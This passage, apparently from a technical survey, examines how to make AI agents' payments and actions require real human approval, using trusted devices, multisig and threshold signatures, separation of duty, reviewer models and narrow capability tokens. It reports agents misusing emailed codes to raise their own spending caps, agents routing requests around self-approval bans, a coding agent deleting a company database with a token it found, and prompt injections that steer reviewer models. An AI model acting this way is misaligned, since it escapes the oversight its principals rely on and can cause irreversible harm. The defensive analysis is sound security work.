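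If the first condition fails, the agent's machine can read everything the device shows and forge the person's replies, so it can impersonate the person to the device. If the second fails, the machine can simulate a device, and the service will enroll a key that the adversary made.

To prove that the conditions are also sufficient, Breckenridge and colleagues give a procedure for each alternative. The two for enrollment are:

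- If the channel from the device to the service is authentic, the device generates a pair of keys and sends the public one over that channel.
- If the channel from the service to the device is confidential, the service uses it to send the device a temporary secret key. The device signs its own public key with the temporary key, and the service accepts only a public key that carries this signature.

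The two for approval are:

- If the channel from the person to the device is authentic, the person sends the message itself to the device, which signs it.
- If the channel from the device to the person is confidential, the device shows the message with a fresh secret code. A person who agrees copies both into the agent's machine, which returns them to the device. The device signs only if the code is right.

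Either enrollment method works with either approval method. The proof assumes the adversary cannot guess a fresh code or forge a signature, so a real device with short codes would have to limit guesses.

### How the bank learns which key to trust

When the manager sets up a new device, the device's public key will usually reach the bank through the agent's machine. The machine could substitute its own key, and the bank would then accept the agent's signatures as the manager's. Even a perfect screen on the real device would not help, because the bank would be checking signatures against the substituted key.

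Attestation prevents the substitution. The device sends evidence that it generated the new key internally, and the bank can check this evidence against the manufacturer's public key. The agent can withhold the evidence but cannot produce it for its own key, so the channel from the device to the bank becomes authentic. Without attestation, the bank has to treat that channel as insecure, and the second condition fails.

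Attestation shows that a device is genuine, but not who owns it, so an attacker could buy the same model and try to enroll it in the manager's name. Breckenridge and colleagues would establish the link between person and device at the start, for example by enrolling the device in a session that the manager opened before the agent had control of the computer.

### Keys that the owner can copy

The manager may also undermine the arrangement. A manager who is tired of approving invoices could copy the device's key into software that the agent controls. The bank could not then tell the agent's signatures from the manager's. A dishonest manager could approve a fraudulent payment and blame the agent.

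Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. The *weak* guarantee is that the arrangement is secure as long as the person does not try to hand approval over to the agent, and the *strong* guarantee is that it is secure even if the person tries. The strong guarantee requires a key that the owner cannot copy, and the key's attestation must include that fact.

The weak guarantee may be enough for someone protecting their own money, since they would mainly harm themselves by giving away the key. A firm that requires its manager to approve payments personally has more reason to want the strong guarantee, and so does a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems but doesn't specify what would count as evidence of it, and Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that strong proofs could help.

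The strong guarantee makes it harder to recover from losing the device, because the owner has no backup of the key. The owner must either enroll again or have a trusted party keep an encrypted copy.

### Trusted screens and buttons

A trusted display is a screen whose contents the agent cannot write or imitate. The screen of a separate device usually qualifies, but a browser window on the agent's machine does not, because the agent can copy its appearance exactly.

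An input is trusted if the agent can neither operate it nor simulate it. A touchscreen controlled by an ordinary phone operating system fails this test. Agents commonly operate phones through accessibility services, which let one app read the screen and tap buttons in another to help users with disabilities. Physical buttons on a hardware wallet and a fingerprint sensor that reports directly to secure hardware both pass.

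Pressing a button conveys only "yes", so the person needs to know what they are approving. If the manager presses a button on a device without a screen, the agent's machine can display a $60 payment while the device signs one for $6,000. With a trusted display next to the button, the manager sees the payment the device is about to sign, and the channel from the manager to the device becomes authentic. In theory, a trusted keypad without a screen would also be enough if the manager typed in the whole payment.

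### Comparing the devices

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these tests to devices and apps that people might use for approvals. They gave credit only for properties that a service could verify.

| Means of approval | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Owner cannot copy key | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | No | No | No | No | None |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | No | No | None |
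| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| App that asks for approval by notification | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| World app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Ledger wallet, key derived from recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Ledger wallet, key that stays in the device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman security key with a screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
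| Countersign phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

An emailed code fails because an agent that can read the inbox can use the code. In the same paper's experiment with a real wallet service, nine of ten models used an emailed code at least once to raise their own spending caps.

Authenticator apps keep their codes out of the inbox, but a code is not tied to a particular action, so an agent that has one can attach it to any request until it expires. The app computes its codes from a secret that is usually shown as a QR code on the computer during setup, and an agent that sees the QR code can generate codes itself.

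Security keys such as YubiKeys meet the second condition, because they can attest to their keys, but not the first, because they have no screen. Balfanz and Felten described the same flaw in smart cards in 1999. The Talisman, which Wultra makes for banks and other businesses, adds a screen and a keypad. The bank sends the details of the action to the device, which displays them and signs only after the user enters a PIN on the keypad.

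Apps that ask for approval by notification come closer. The comparison uses Duo Mobile and assumes its best configuration, in which each approval requires a fingerprint or face scan and every fallback is turned off. But an activation code on the computer's screen authorizes enrollment, so an agent that reads the code can enroll its own key. Duo may check for this on Android, but a bank cannot verify that it does. A bank willing to trust Duo for this check and the rest of the process could get a strong guarantee on Android.

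The World app is part of a system that uses iris scans to establish that each account belongs to a different human. The scans do not show that the human approved a particular payment. By default, the user approves a payment by tapping the phone's touchscreen, and software can imitate a tap.

The guarantee a Ledger wallet provides depends on which key it uses. Most Ledger apps derive their keys from a recovery phrase, which the owner writes down to restore the wallet if it breaks. Those keys provide only the weak guarantee, because the owner could type the same phrase into the agent's software. The hardware also has a key that never leaves it, which could support the strong guarantee. That would require a new app, so the table shows what the hardware makes possible rather than what Ledger's current apps provide.

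### Countersign

Countersign is the prototype that Breckenridge and colleagues built to show that an ordinary phone can provide the strong guarantee. The core logic takes about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each of the Android and iPhone apps. It works as follows:

1. At enrollment, the app generates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the public key to the service with an attestation.
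2. The service checks that the attestation is genuine and that it covers this app and this key.
3. When an action needs approval, the app displays the message.
4. The person approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the secure hardware signs the exact text that the app displayed.

Approving a message by fingerprint on a phone depends on the operating system to show the right message. The secure hardware verifies the fingerprint, but not what was on the screen at the time. Android once had a feature that fixed this problem by having the secure hardware draw the message itself and sign what it had drawn. Google abandoned the feature because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain.

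The Android version has stronger evidence that the operating system is sound. Google's servers confirm that the phone is certified, that its system software is unmodified and that the app is genuine. The attestation also shows that the hardware requires a fingerprint or face scan for every signature. Countersign blocks other apps from drawing over its approval screen and asks Google for a new confirmation each time. But the phone checks its system software only at startup, so an attacker who takes over the system later can go unnoticed until the next restart.

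On an iPhone, Apple's attestation confirms that the app and the device are genuine, but not that the owner has left the phone's built-in restrictions in place. The attested key also cannot require a face scan, so Countersign creates a second key that does and uses the attested key to certify it. The service must rely on the app's report that the second key has this requirement, which is safe only while the operating system is intact. The iPhone version never repeats the attestation after enrollment, so a later attack could go unnoticed.

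A phone also runs many other programs, and its owner might install an agent on it. A hardware wallet has much less software to attack, but the owner has to buy it and carry it around.

### Objections and omissions

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compared approval on a phone with approval on a confirmation screen that trusted code displayed on the agent's own computer, and found no measurable benefit from the phone. Simulated approvers or language models made the decisions, and no people took part. Kodathala and colleagues also note that the on-computer screen stops being independent of the agent if the agent takes over that computer. A second device is most useful in that situation, so a firm that is confident its agent cannot escape its restrictions may gain little from one.

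The theorem also assumes that the device can be trusted. *Ledger Announces New Phone-Like Crypto Wallet at the Worst Possible Time* (Torpey, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Ledger was dealing with a supply-chain attack. The analytics firm Bitquery linked the attack to the theft of $102 million from 324 wallets, a figure that Ledger had not confirmed. If someone tampers with a device before it reaches the manager, its screen and buttons may no longer be trustworthy. Attestation may not reveal the tampering, depending on which part the attacker changed.

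Breckenridge and colleagues assume that agents cannot physically handle devices. They concede that a person determined to avoid approving requests could set up a camera and a motor to press the button. They think that few people would do this and that anyone who did would find it hard to blame the agent.

They also leave out whether the person understands or pays attention to the request, and which actions need approval. The service chooses those actions and has to enforce the choice, so banks and other services would have to change their software.

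## The case for requiring several signers

A trusted screen protects the finance manager from the agent's computer, but the firm is still at risk if the manager is careless, dishonest, deceived or under threat, because the device will sign anyway. Supporters of multisig conclude that a serious action should require more than one signer, however good the device.

Supporters of requiring several signers can point to Paxos, which issues PayPal's digital dollar. In October 2025, a typo turned an intended transfer of $300 million into the creation of about $300 trillion, and Paxos took about 22 minutes to destroy the excess. Lit Protocol, which has a commercial interest in the story because it sells key-management technology, reports that the security firm Halborn found that a single account could create unlimited amounts without a second signature. Almost anyone asked to co-sign would have noticed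 a sum larger than the world's annual economic output.

### The two-person rule

The US military applies this principle to nuclear weapons through its two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to take part in certain actions. *Two-man rule*, a short online primer from The President and the Bomb, describes how missile silos enforce the rule physically. A launch requires two keys to be turned at nearly the same time, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both.

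The two-person rule applies mostly during maintenance and storage. A 2013 US Air Force instruction requires each unit to mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. Both members of a team must have passed a vetting programme and safety training, and each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized act promptly. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* also requires both people to be in a position to see what is going on and to have the relevant technical knowledge, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads would not count as the second person.

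"Sigma 14" access covers secrets about how to defeat a weapon's safeguards. The Department of Defense bars anyone who has it from two-person teams that could reach a weapon, probably because such a person might do something a partner would not recognize as wrong.

The Department of Defense wants a weapon that always works when the president authorizes it and never works otherwise. Requiring a second person helps prevent unauthorized use, but that person can also get in the way of authorized use by being absent or refusing. The rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

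### Separation of duty in business

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) brought the idea into computing as one of its design principles, separation of privilege. The paper argues that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Its examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear launch.

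Businesses usually divide a transaction into steps done by different people. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) describes a purchase as four steps: authorizing the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording the invoice, and authorizing the payment. An employee who controlled all four could order from an invented company and pay it for nothing. If a different employee does each step, no one records a delivery from the invented company, so the records don't match and the payment stops. The paper's basic rule is that a person who may create or certify a procedure for changing the accounts may not also carry it out.

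This is called separation of duty. It differs from having four people sign the same form because each employee sees a different part of the purchase. The warehouse worker, for example, knows whether forty chairs arrived, even if the invoice is wrong. Clark and Wilson accepted that employees could still collude, and suggested choosing people for sensitive tasks at random so that a would-be thief could not count on being paired with an accomplice.

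### How several keys become one approval

In the simplest form of multisig, each signer has a separate signing key. The firm gives the bank a list of five public keys and a rule that any three are enough. Each signer signs the full details of the payment, and the bank counts the valid signatures from different keys on the list.

A rule requiring several signers works only if the software counts the signers correctly. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) applies such a rule to decisions about AI agents that a safety system has halted, and tests it against attackers who hold too few keys. When the attacker combined one genuine signature with a forged one, the software rejected all 1,000 attempts. Another test covered an attacker who tries to have the same key counted twice. These tests show that the software can count keys correctly, but they can't show that two different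 keys belong to two different people.

A threshold signature gives the bank only one signature to check. The signers hold shares of a single key, and they produce the signature without putting the shares together. The Ethereum IPTF, a group that advises institutions on using the Ethereum blockchain privately, gives the example of a bank whose compliance, operations and treasury departments each hold a share, with any two needed to move a bond. With very small numbers, the method works like this:

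1. **Sharing the key.** Suppose the key is 7. Choose a random straight line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x. Compliance gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 10. Operations gets 13 and treasury gets 16. One point lies on infinitely many lines, so a single share reveals nothing about the key, but two shares fix the line.
2. **Checking the request.** Operations proposes a transfer. A program checks the recipient and the amount against the policy, and compliance approves.
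3. **Committing.** Compliance and operations pick fresh random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and exchange commitments to them, which fix the numbers without revealing them. From the commitments and the exact message, both compute the same number c.
4. **Signing in parts.** Compliance computes r₁ + c × 2 × 10. Operations computes r₂ − c × 13. The multipliers 2 and −1 depend only on which two departments are signing.
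5. **Combining.** Anyone can add the two results. The sum is (r₁ + r₂) + 7c, which is exactly what someone who held the whole key would have produced.

Nobody computed 7. The random numbers hide the shares. Because c depends on the message, a partial signature for one transfer can't be used for another. Real schemes use numbers about 77 digits long and add further protections. Whoever draws the line in the first step knows the key, so in stricter schemes the signers create their shares together and the whole key never exists anywhere.

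In *Mask-FROST*, Zhu (2026) describes FROST as the most efficient scheme of this family. It needs two rounds of messages, one to commit and one to sign. Zhu's variant aims to stay secure against an attacker who chooses during the attack which signers to corrupt, as a real intruder would.

Both methods aim at the guarantee that *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) gives for the custody of digital assets: if fewer than the required number of parties are compromised, they can neither authorize anything nor learn the secret. Several ordinary signatures show which people signed, whereas a threshold signature looks the same whoever took part, so the bank in the example needs a log of who approved. However, a threshold signature works with any service that accepts one ordinary signature, even if the service doesn't support multisig.

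*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for robots controlled by language models, compares two ways of requiring several signers. If r people sign separately, the robot has to check r signatures, while a threshold signature needs only one check but a more complicated setup. Either burden is small compared with the time supervisors may take to answer. To save time, supervisors could approve a class of low-risk actions in advance, but *AuthGuard-R* would still tie each high-risk approval to one robot, one version of the mission and an expiry time.

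### Threshold signing for agents

Zheng and Zhang (2026) apply threshold signatures to agents in *From Review to Authorization*. In their system, KITA, several reviewers consider an agent's proposed action, and enough of them must contribute partial signatures before it can go ahead. KITA keeps the key shares outside the language model's process. A prompt injection that takes over one reviewing model can change its vote but can't make it reveal its key share, because the model has no access to the share.

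The design protects against a compromised minority, but if the same text deceives most of the reviewers, their shares will produce a valid signature. The protection also depends on the isolation being real. *Approval Laundering* (2026) relies on a similar argument for its own approval tokens, but its pilot stored the key in a file that the agent's user account could read, and the paper did not test whether an agent could take the key.

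### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose each of n signers wrongly approves a bad request with probability p, independently of the others, and the action needs k approvals. The probability that the bad request goes through is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers out of n. For 3 of 5 signers and p = 0.1, the terms are:

- exactly three fail: 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0081
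- exactly four fail: 5 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five fail: 0.00001

The total is about 0.0086, so the arrangement fails less than a tenth as often as one signer would.

Now suppose there is a 0.05 probability that something defeats all five signers at once, such as a false invoice they all rely on. The probability of failure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058, most of which comes from the shared cause. The table compares several rules. Its last column gives the chance that a good request gets stuck, assuming each signer is independently unavailable one time in ten.

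| Signatures needed | Bad request approved, independent signers | Bad request approved, with shared cause | Good request stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.19 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.028 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.127 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.058 | 0.0086 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.050 | 0.41 |

Requiring all five signatures makes independent error almost impossible, but it blocks two good requests in five and still fails one time in twenty because of the shared cause. Halving the probability of the shared cause would help much more. With 3 of 5 signers, it would lower the failure rate from 0.058 to 0.033. Adding signers could not achieve this while the probability of the shared cause stayed at 0.05.

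### Nine keys, one organization

Ronin, a service for moving cryptocurrency in and out of the online game Axie Infinity, lost about $620 million in March 2022. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that held the keys. If each validator had independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance of an attacker controlling at least five would have been less than one in a thousand.

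But Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. By Ronin's account, another belonged to the Axie DAO, an organization of the game's community, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a period of heavy traffic. That arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody withdrew the permission. An attacker who got into Sky Mavis's systems therefore had all five signatures. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user complained that they couldn't withdraw money.

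The signatures were valid and met the threshold, but the keys were not independent. Ronin later raised the threshold to eight of nine, which Sky Mavis's own keys could not meet. Counting the keys or listing their nominal owners would not have revealed the weakness beforehand, because an old administrative setting connected the fifth key to the other four.

### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear facility can make it less secure, for three reasons. First, the guards may share a weakness, and any new guard may be the thief. Second, guards may shirk because they assume someone else is watching. Third, managers who feel safer may take more risks.

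The table shows a version of the first problem. A firm that goes from requiring 2 of 3 signers to 2 of 5, perhaps to cover holidays, nearly triples the chance that a bad request gets through, because an attacker still needs only two signers but now has five to choose from.

Shirking can be worse. If the presence of colleagues makes each of five signers miss a quarter of the bad requests instead of a tenth, a 3-of-5 rule lets through about 10% of them, which is no better than one signer who knows that nobody else will check. For example, a manager might sign an invoice because two others have already signed it or will look at it later.

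The usual reply is to make the signers different, and Sagan's argument is a good guide to how. Signers from different organizations don't have the same boss or face the same intruder, and signers with devices from different makers don't receive the same faulty update. Most important for agents, signers who use different sources of information aren't all misled by the same false invoice. For example, the finance manager could compare the payment with the order, someone in purchasing could look up the account number in the signed contract, and an outside accountant could telephone the supplier. If all three instead read a summary that the agent wrote, they provide little more protection than one signer. The signers at Bybit were in much the same position when they all approved transactions they couldn't check.

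Giving each signer a separate question to check also makes shirking harder, because the signer who is supposed to telephone the supplier can't assume that someone else has done it. But these checks take more work than clicking "approve", so a firm will do them for only a few payments. Independent signers can also refuse to sign. The Ethereum IPTF says the main remaining risk of its arrangement is that a custody company may refuse to co-sign, which freezes the assets.

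### Rules that require a second person

Software companies commonly require a colleague to review each change to a program before it goes live. A developer could bypass this review by telling a coding agent to write a change and then approving it as though a colleague had written it. GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, prevented this when it introduced its coding agent in 2025. The agent can't approve its own change, and where a project requires review, approval from the developer who requested the change doesn't count, so someone else must approve it.

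Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do the most damage in those areas. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

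The Act requires only modest independence between the two people. According to its preamble, both may belong to the same organization, one may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Two officers who look at the same two photographs after the same software has matched the faces rely on much of the same information.

A log entry is also weak evidence, because in many designs the service that asks for an approval could fabricate it (Kumaresan, 2026). *Counter-sign*, Kumaresan's draft internet standard for approving agents' actions, requires each approver to sign with a key that the service doesn't hold, and an action can require several approvers. One of its worked examples is a social-media post that two approvers must both sign.

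### Four roles for a privileged agent

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, divides the work, as Clark and Wilson's firm did, and measures the result. The agent can run commands and change files on a Windows computer, and four roles stand between its wishes and their effects:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate, a program with 17 rules, answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person must approve, and silence counts as refusal.
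- The executor runs only what the gate has approved. Before it does, it computes the hash of the file again, to make sure that nobody has changed it since the approval. Each approval works once.
- The auditor reads the log of all this on a schedule.

The gate, its rules and the log are outside the area the agent can write to. Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including 117 workable attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate by expressing it differently. Without any protection, 98.3% of these attempts succeeded. A simple gate that looked for forbidden text reduced this to 43.6%, and the complete set of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, through which the operating system restricts which files a program can change, reduced it to 7.7%.

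As Jing emphasizes, the last and largest improvement after the simple gate therefore came from confinement rather than from dividing the work. The executor's second check did help against a different attack, in which the agent altered a file after its approval. Adding that check raised the share of attempts stopped from 61.3% to 90.3%. In an earlier version, the gate had checked only the description of the action, so the agent could get one file approved and run another.

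These figures are partly pessimistic, because Jing counted every "ask" as though someone had said yes. They are also partly simulated, because Jing predicted the sandbox's behaviour in most cases. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks on the real system, and 66 of them gave the sandbox a fair test. Five of those 66 (7.6%) had a real effect, which closely matches the simulated rate, but none of the five were attacks that the simulation had predicted would have one.

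The main drawback was that the design refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it permitted changes in fewer folders than the gate's rules did. Making the two folder lists match would probably prevent most of these refusals. The checks took milliseconds once Jing had fixed a fault that slowed them as the log grew. When eight programs wrote to the log at once, it lost 31% of the records, so the auditor would have been reviewing an incomplete history. A fix stopped the losses but made each entry about four and a half times slower to write.

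### A second model as co-signer

Another AI model can be a faster and cheaper second signer than a person. It can read every invoice at any hour and notice oddities that no rule covers. But according to an industry analysis cited by Jing, a person can't approve their own request, while agents can get around that restriction by sending requests through one another. If the firm's payment agent can write to its reviewing agent, the two may amount to a single signer.

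Jing also tested models as approvers. Three models from different companies were told to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, and each judged 150 cases five times. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure overstates how often they agreed outright, because Jing again counted a request for confirmation as permission. Still, one model treated the words "please execute this" as authorization. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

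Requiring all three models to approve would have helped little. Of the 59 disguised attacks in the sample, they let through 53, 56 and 59, so they blocked six, three and none. Even if no two models blocked the same attack, a unanimous vote would have stopped only nine.

How a firm counts the model's signature matters as much as how good the model is, because a weak model can be harmless as an extra veto but dangerous as a substitute for a person. Suppose two managers each miss one bad request in ten, and a model misses nine in ten, like the best of Jing's three on disguised attacks. If errors are independent and all three must sign, adding the model reduces the chance of approving a bad request from 0.01 to 0.009. If any two signatures are enough, the chance rises to 0.172, because an attacker now needs to deceive only one manager and the model.

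An extra veto can also block legitimate tasks. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one model reviewed what another had found before a program carried out the task. In one attack, a document falsely claimed that somebody had already approved the task. The reviewing model approved no unsafe tasks, but the claim also led it to refuse about half of the legitimate ones. When another call to the same model removed such claims before the review, these refusals fell to 7%. The reviewer then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but a fixed policy check stopped them.

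In the other attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the reviewer's judgement with a forged approval. All the unsafe tasks went through when the reviewer's approval was the only safeguard, and none did when the program also required a signed token and checked the policy itself. When they then gave the attacker the signing key and tested the two protections separately, the policy check blocked every unsafe task but the token blocked none. The policy in most of these trials came from the same labels that marked tasks as unsafe, so a perfect score was expected, but a policy they wrote without the labels did equally well on the 60 tasks.

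*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes what signatures can prevent from what a model will try to do. It compared rules that required one signature, both of two, or two of three, while an attacker controlled some of the signers. When the attacker controlled too few signers to satisfy the rule, nobody could construct a valid approval for a false claim, and Claude, one of the models tested, never chose the action that the false claim called for. When the attacker controlled enough signers, Claude chose that action in 40% of cases under the one-signature rule and 33% when both signatures were needed. Another model, Nemotron, proposed protected actions in 40% to 50% of cases under several conditions where no valid false approval could exist, and only a check at the point of execution can stop a model that does this. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude used genuine approvals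 in 0.8% of cases, so the extra signatures may have prevented nearly all of the useful work.

Even an honest reviewer can make decisions worse if it has the power to change them. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) measured how often a reviewing model corrected an agent's wrong decisions and how often it changed right decisions to wrong ones. The rates varied widely between two models and two kinds of task. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of the actions it could take stopped one model from changing right decisions to wrong ones, but that model then also failed to make useful corrections. The other model still made some right decisions wrong. A firm would have to test its own reviewer on its own invoices, and test it again whenever the underlying model changed.

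## The case for giving the agent only narrow authority

A locked device, a manager with a trusted screen and a group of co-signers all protect the firm by refusing bad requests. Supporters of narrow authority would rather limit the bad requests the agent can make. If the firm permits only the payment the agent's task needs, that payment can go through without review, and the bank automatically rejects any other. The manager reviews only the requests that fall outside the permission.

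### What a broad credential cost PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent used an API token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent had found the token in an unrelated file. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

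Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." But the token the agent found worked for whoever held it, so the agent had as much power as if PocketOS had given it the token.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered everything in the user's Railway account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the company had not made the choice obvious. A token for a test environment could not have touched the live database, but one for the live project probably could have, because these scopes limit where a token works rather than what it can do there.

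Railway recovered the data. It now waits 48 hours before finalizing deletions that programs request, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Previously, only deletions made on its dashboard had this delay. The same mistake can now be reversed, but an agent with a broad token could still do other damage, such as copying customers' records.

### Names that carry permission

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the alternative in their 1966 paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running program and stores it where the program cannot edit it. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of memory, and records what the program may do with it, such as read but not write. The program can reach an object only through an entry in its list, so the same entry names the object and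 permits its use.

Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy because the file names it received carried no permission. If the agent can pay an account only by presenting a capability, meaning a token that permits payment to that account, an account number in a supplier's invoice is not enough to get that account paid, because the supplier cannot provide the token. The protection is lost if the firm gives the agent one token that works for every account, because the agent would then combine its own permission with an account number chosen by someone else, as the compiler did with file names.

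### Delegation, narrowing, revocation and confinement

Mark Miller and others extended the idea to programming languages. In the object-capability approach, which Miller set out in the 2006 thesis *Robust Composition*, a program can act on an object only if it holds a reference to that object, and it cannot forge references. It must start with the reference, create the object itself, or receive the reference from a program that already holds it. A firm can therefore work out what an agent could ever reach by tracing which programs can pass references to which others.

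Suppose the finance system has the power to pay any supplier up to $10,000. It can *delegate* that power in full or *narrow* it first. To narrow it, the system creates a small program that accepts one payment to one supplier and forwards it to the bank. It gives the agent a reference only to that program, so the agent cannot reach the wider power.

The small program can also contain a switch that lets the finance system *revoke* the agent's permission without affecting anyone else's. Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro used this construction in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) to answer the common claim that capabilities can't be revoked.

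*Confinement* means running a program on private data without letting it pass the data on. Butler Lampson posed the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A capability system can start the program with access only to the data and to one place for its answer. An agent confined like this could total the payroll but not email it to anyone. Narrow permissions do not close the covert channels Lampson also warned of, in which a program signals to an outsider through a side effect such as how heavily it loads the computer.

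Modern systems often implement capabilities as signed text tokens, which are easier to send between companies but also easier to steal. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the operating system never gave the program anything it could copy to an outsider. Because a signed token can be copied, it needs extra protection, such as a rule that only one named agent may use it.

### One payment to the cleaner

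Suppose the firm expects a bill of about $430 from its office cleaner. Its purchasing system, which the agent cannot edit, issues a signed token with these terms:

- **Payee:** the account in the cleaner's contract
- **Amount:** at most $500
- **Uses:** one
- **Expiry:** Friday at 5 p.m.
- **Holder:** this invoice agent

The payment service checks the token's signature and holder, confirms that it hasn't been used or revoked, and compares the proposed payment with its terms. The service makes these checks even if a prompt injection has taken over the agent.

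| What the steered agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pay the attacker's account | Refused |
| Pay the cleaner $5,000 | Refused |
| Pay the cleaner $430 twice | The second payment fails |
| Pay the cleaner next week | Refused |
| Pay $500 on a $430 bill | The cleaner gets $70 too much |
| Pay for cleaning that never happened | The cleaner gets up to $500 |
| Pay $1 | The payment uses up the token, and the bill remains unpaid |
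| Do nothing | The bill remains unpaid |

The firm can lose at most $500, and it would know whom to ask for the money. A hash of the exact payment would also have prevented the $70 overpayment, but because the token allows a range, the agent doesn't have to ask the manager whenever the cleaner adds $15 for supplies. With forty such tokens, the agent could misdirect more in total, and payments that are each within their token's terms may still add up to something the firm would have refused.

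### The powerbox

The firm knew its cleaner in advance, but often nobody knows which file or payee a task will need until the work has started. A powerbox lets the user grant permission at that point.

A word processor normally runs with access to all of its user's files, but needs only the ones the user opens. With a powerbox, it starts with access to none. When the user clicks "Open", the word processor asks the operating system to show a file dialog. The operating system draws the dialog itself, so the word processor cannot see the list of files or click on one. When the user picks a file, the operating system gives the word processor access to only that file. Marc Stiegler, Miller and their colleagues built this into CapDesk, an experimental desktop, in the early 2000s, and Apple uses a powerbox for restricted apps on the Mac.

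Choosing a file also grants access to it, so the user never sees a separate permission request. For the invoice agent, the finance manager could choose a supplier from the firm's own list in a window that the agent cannot write to, and that choice would create a token for the supplier. The agent could still recommend the wrong supplier. An agent processing hundreds of files would either interrupt the user hundreds of times or ask for a whole folder, which would restore some of the broad access that the powerbox was meant to remove.

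### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to shopping. The user signs a *mandate*, which the agent can present as proof of what it may buy. If the user is present, the shop prepares a cart with exact items and prices, and the user signs a cart mandate for it, which is effect binding. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which resembles the cleaner's token and sets conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate showing that an agent took part.

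An intent mandate is only as narrow as the conditions that code can check. If the user asks for a comfortable chair for under $300, code can check the price but not the comfort, and a shop could plant text in its product description to win the sale. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) cites Debi and Zhu's prompt injection attacks on AP2 as evidence that signed consent alone does not remove the risk. The shop or bank still has to compare each purchase with terms that the agent could not influence.

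### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues released in 2025 and published in 2026 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps the model that plans a task away from any text an attacker could have written. If the manager asks it to pay the cleaner's latest invoice, the work goes like this:

1. A planning model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program: find the latest email from the cleaner, extract the amount, look up the account in the supplier list, and pay.
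2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When it needs the amount, it gives the email to another model that has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The policy might forbid a payment to any account number that came from an email.

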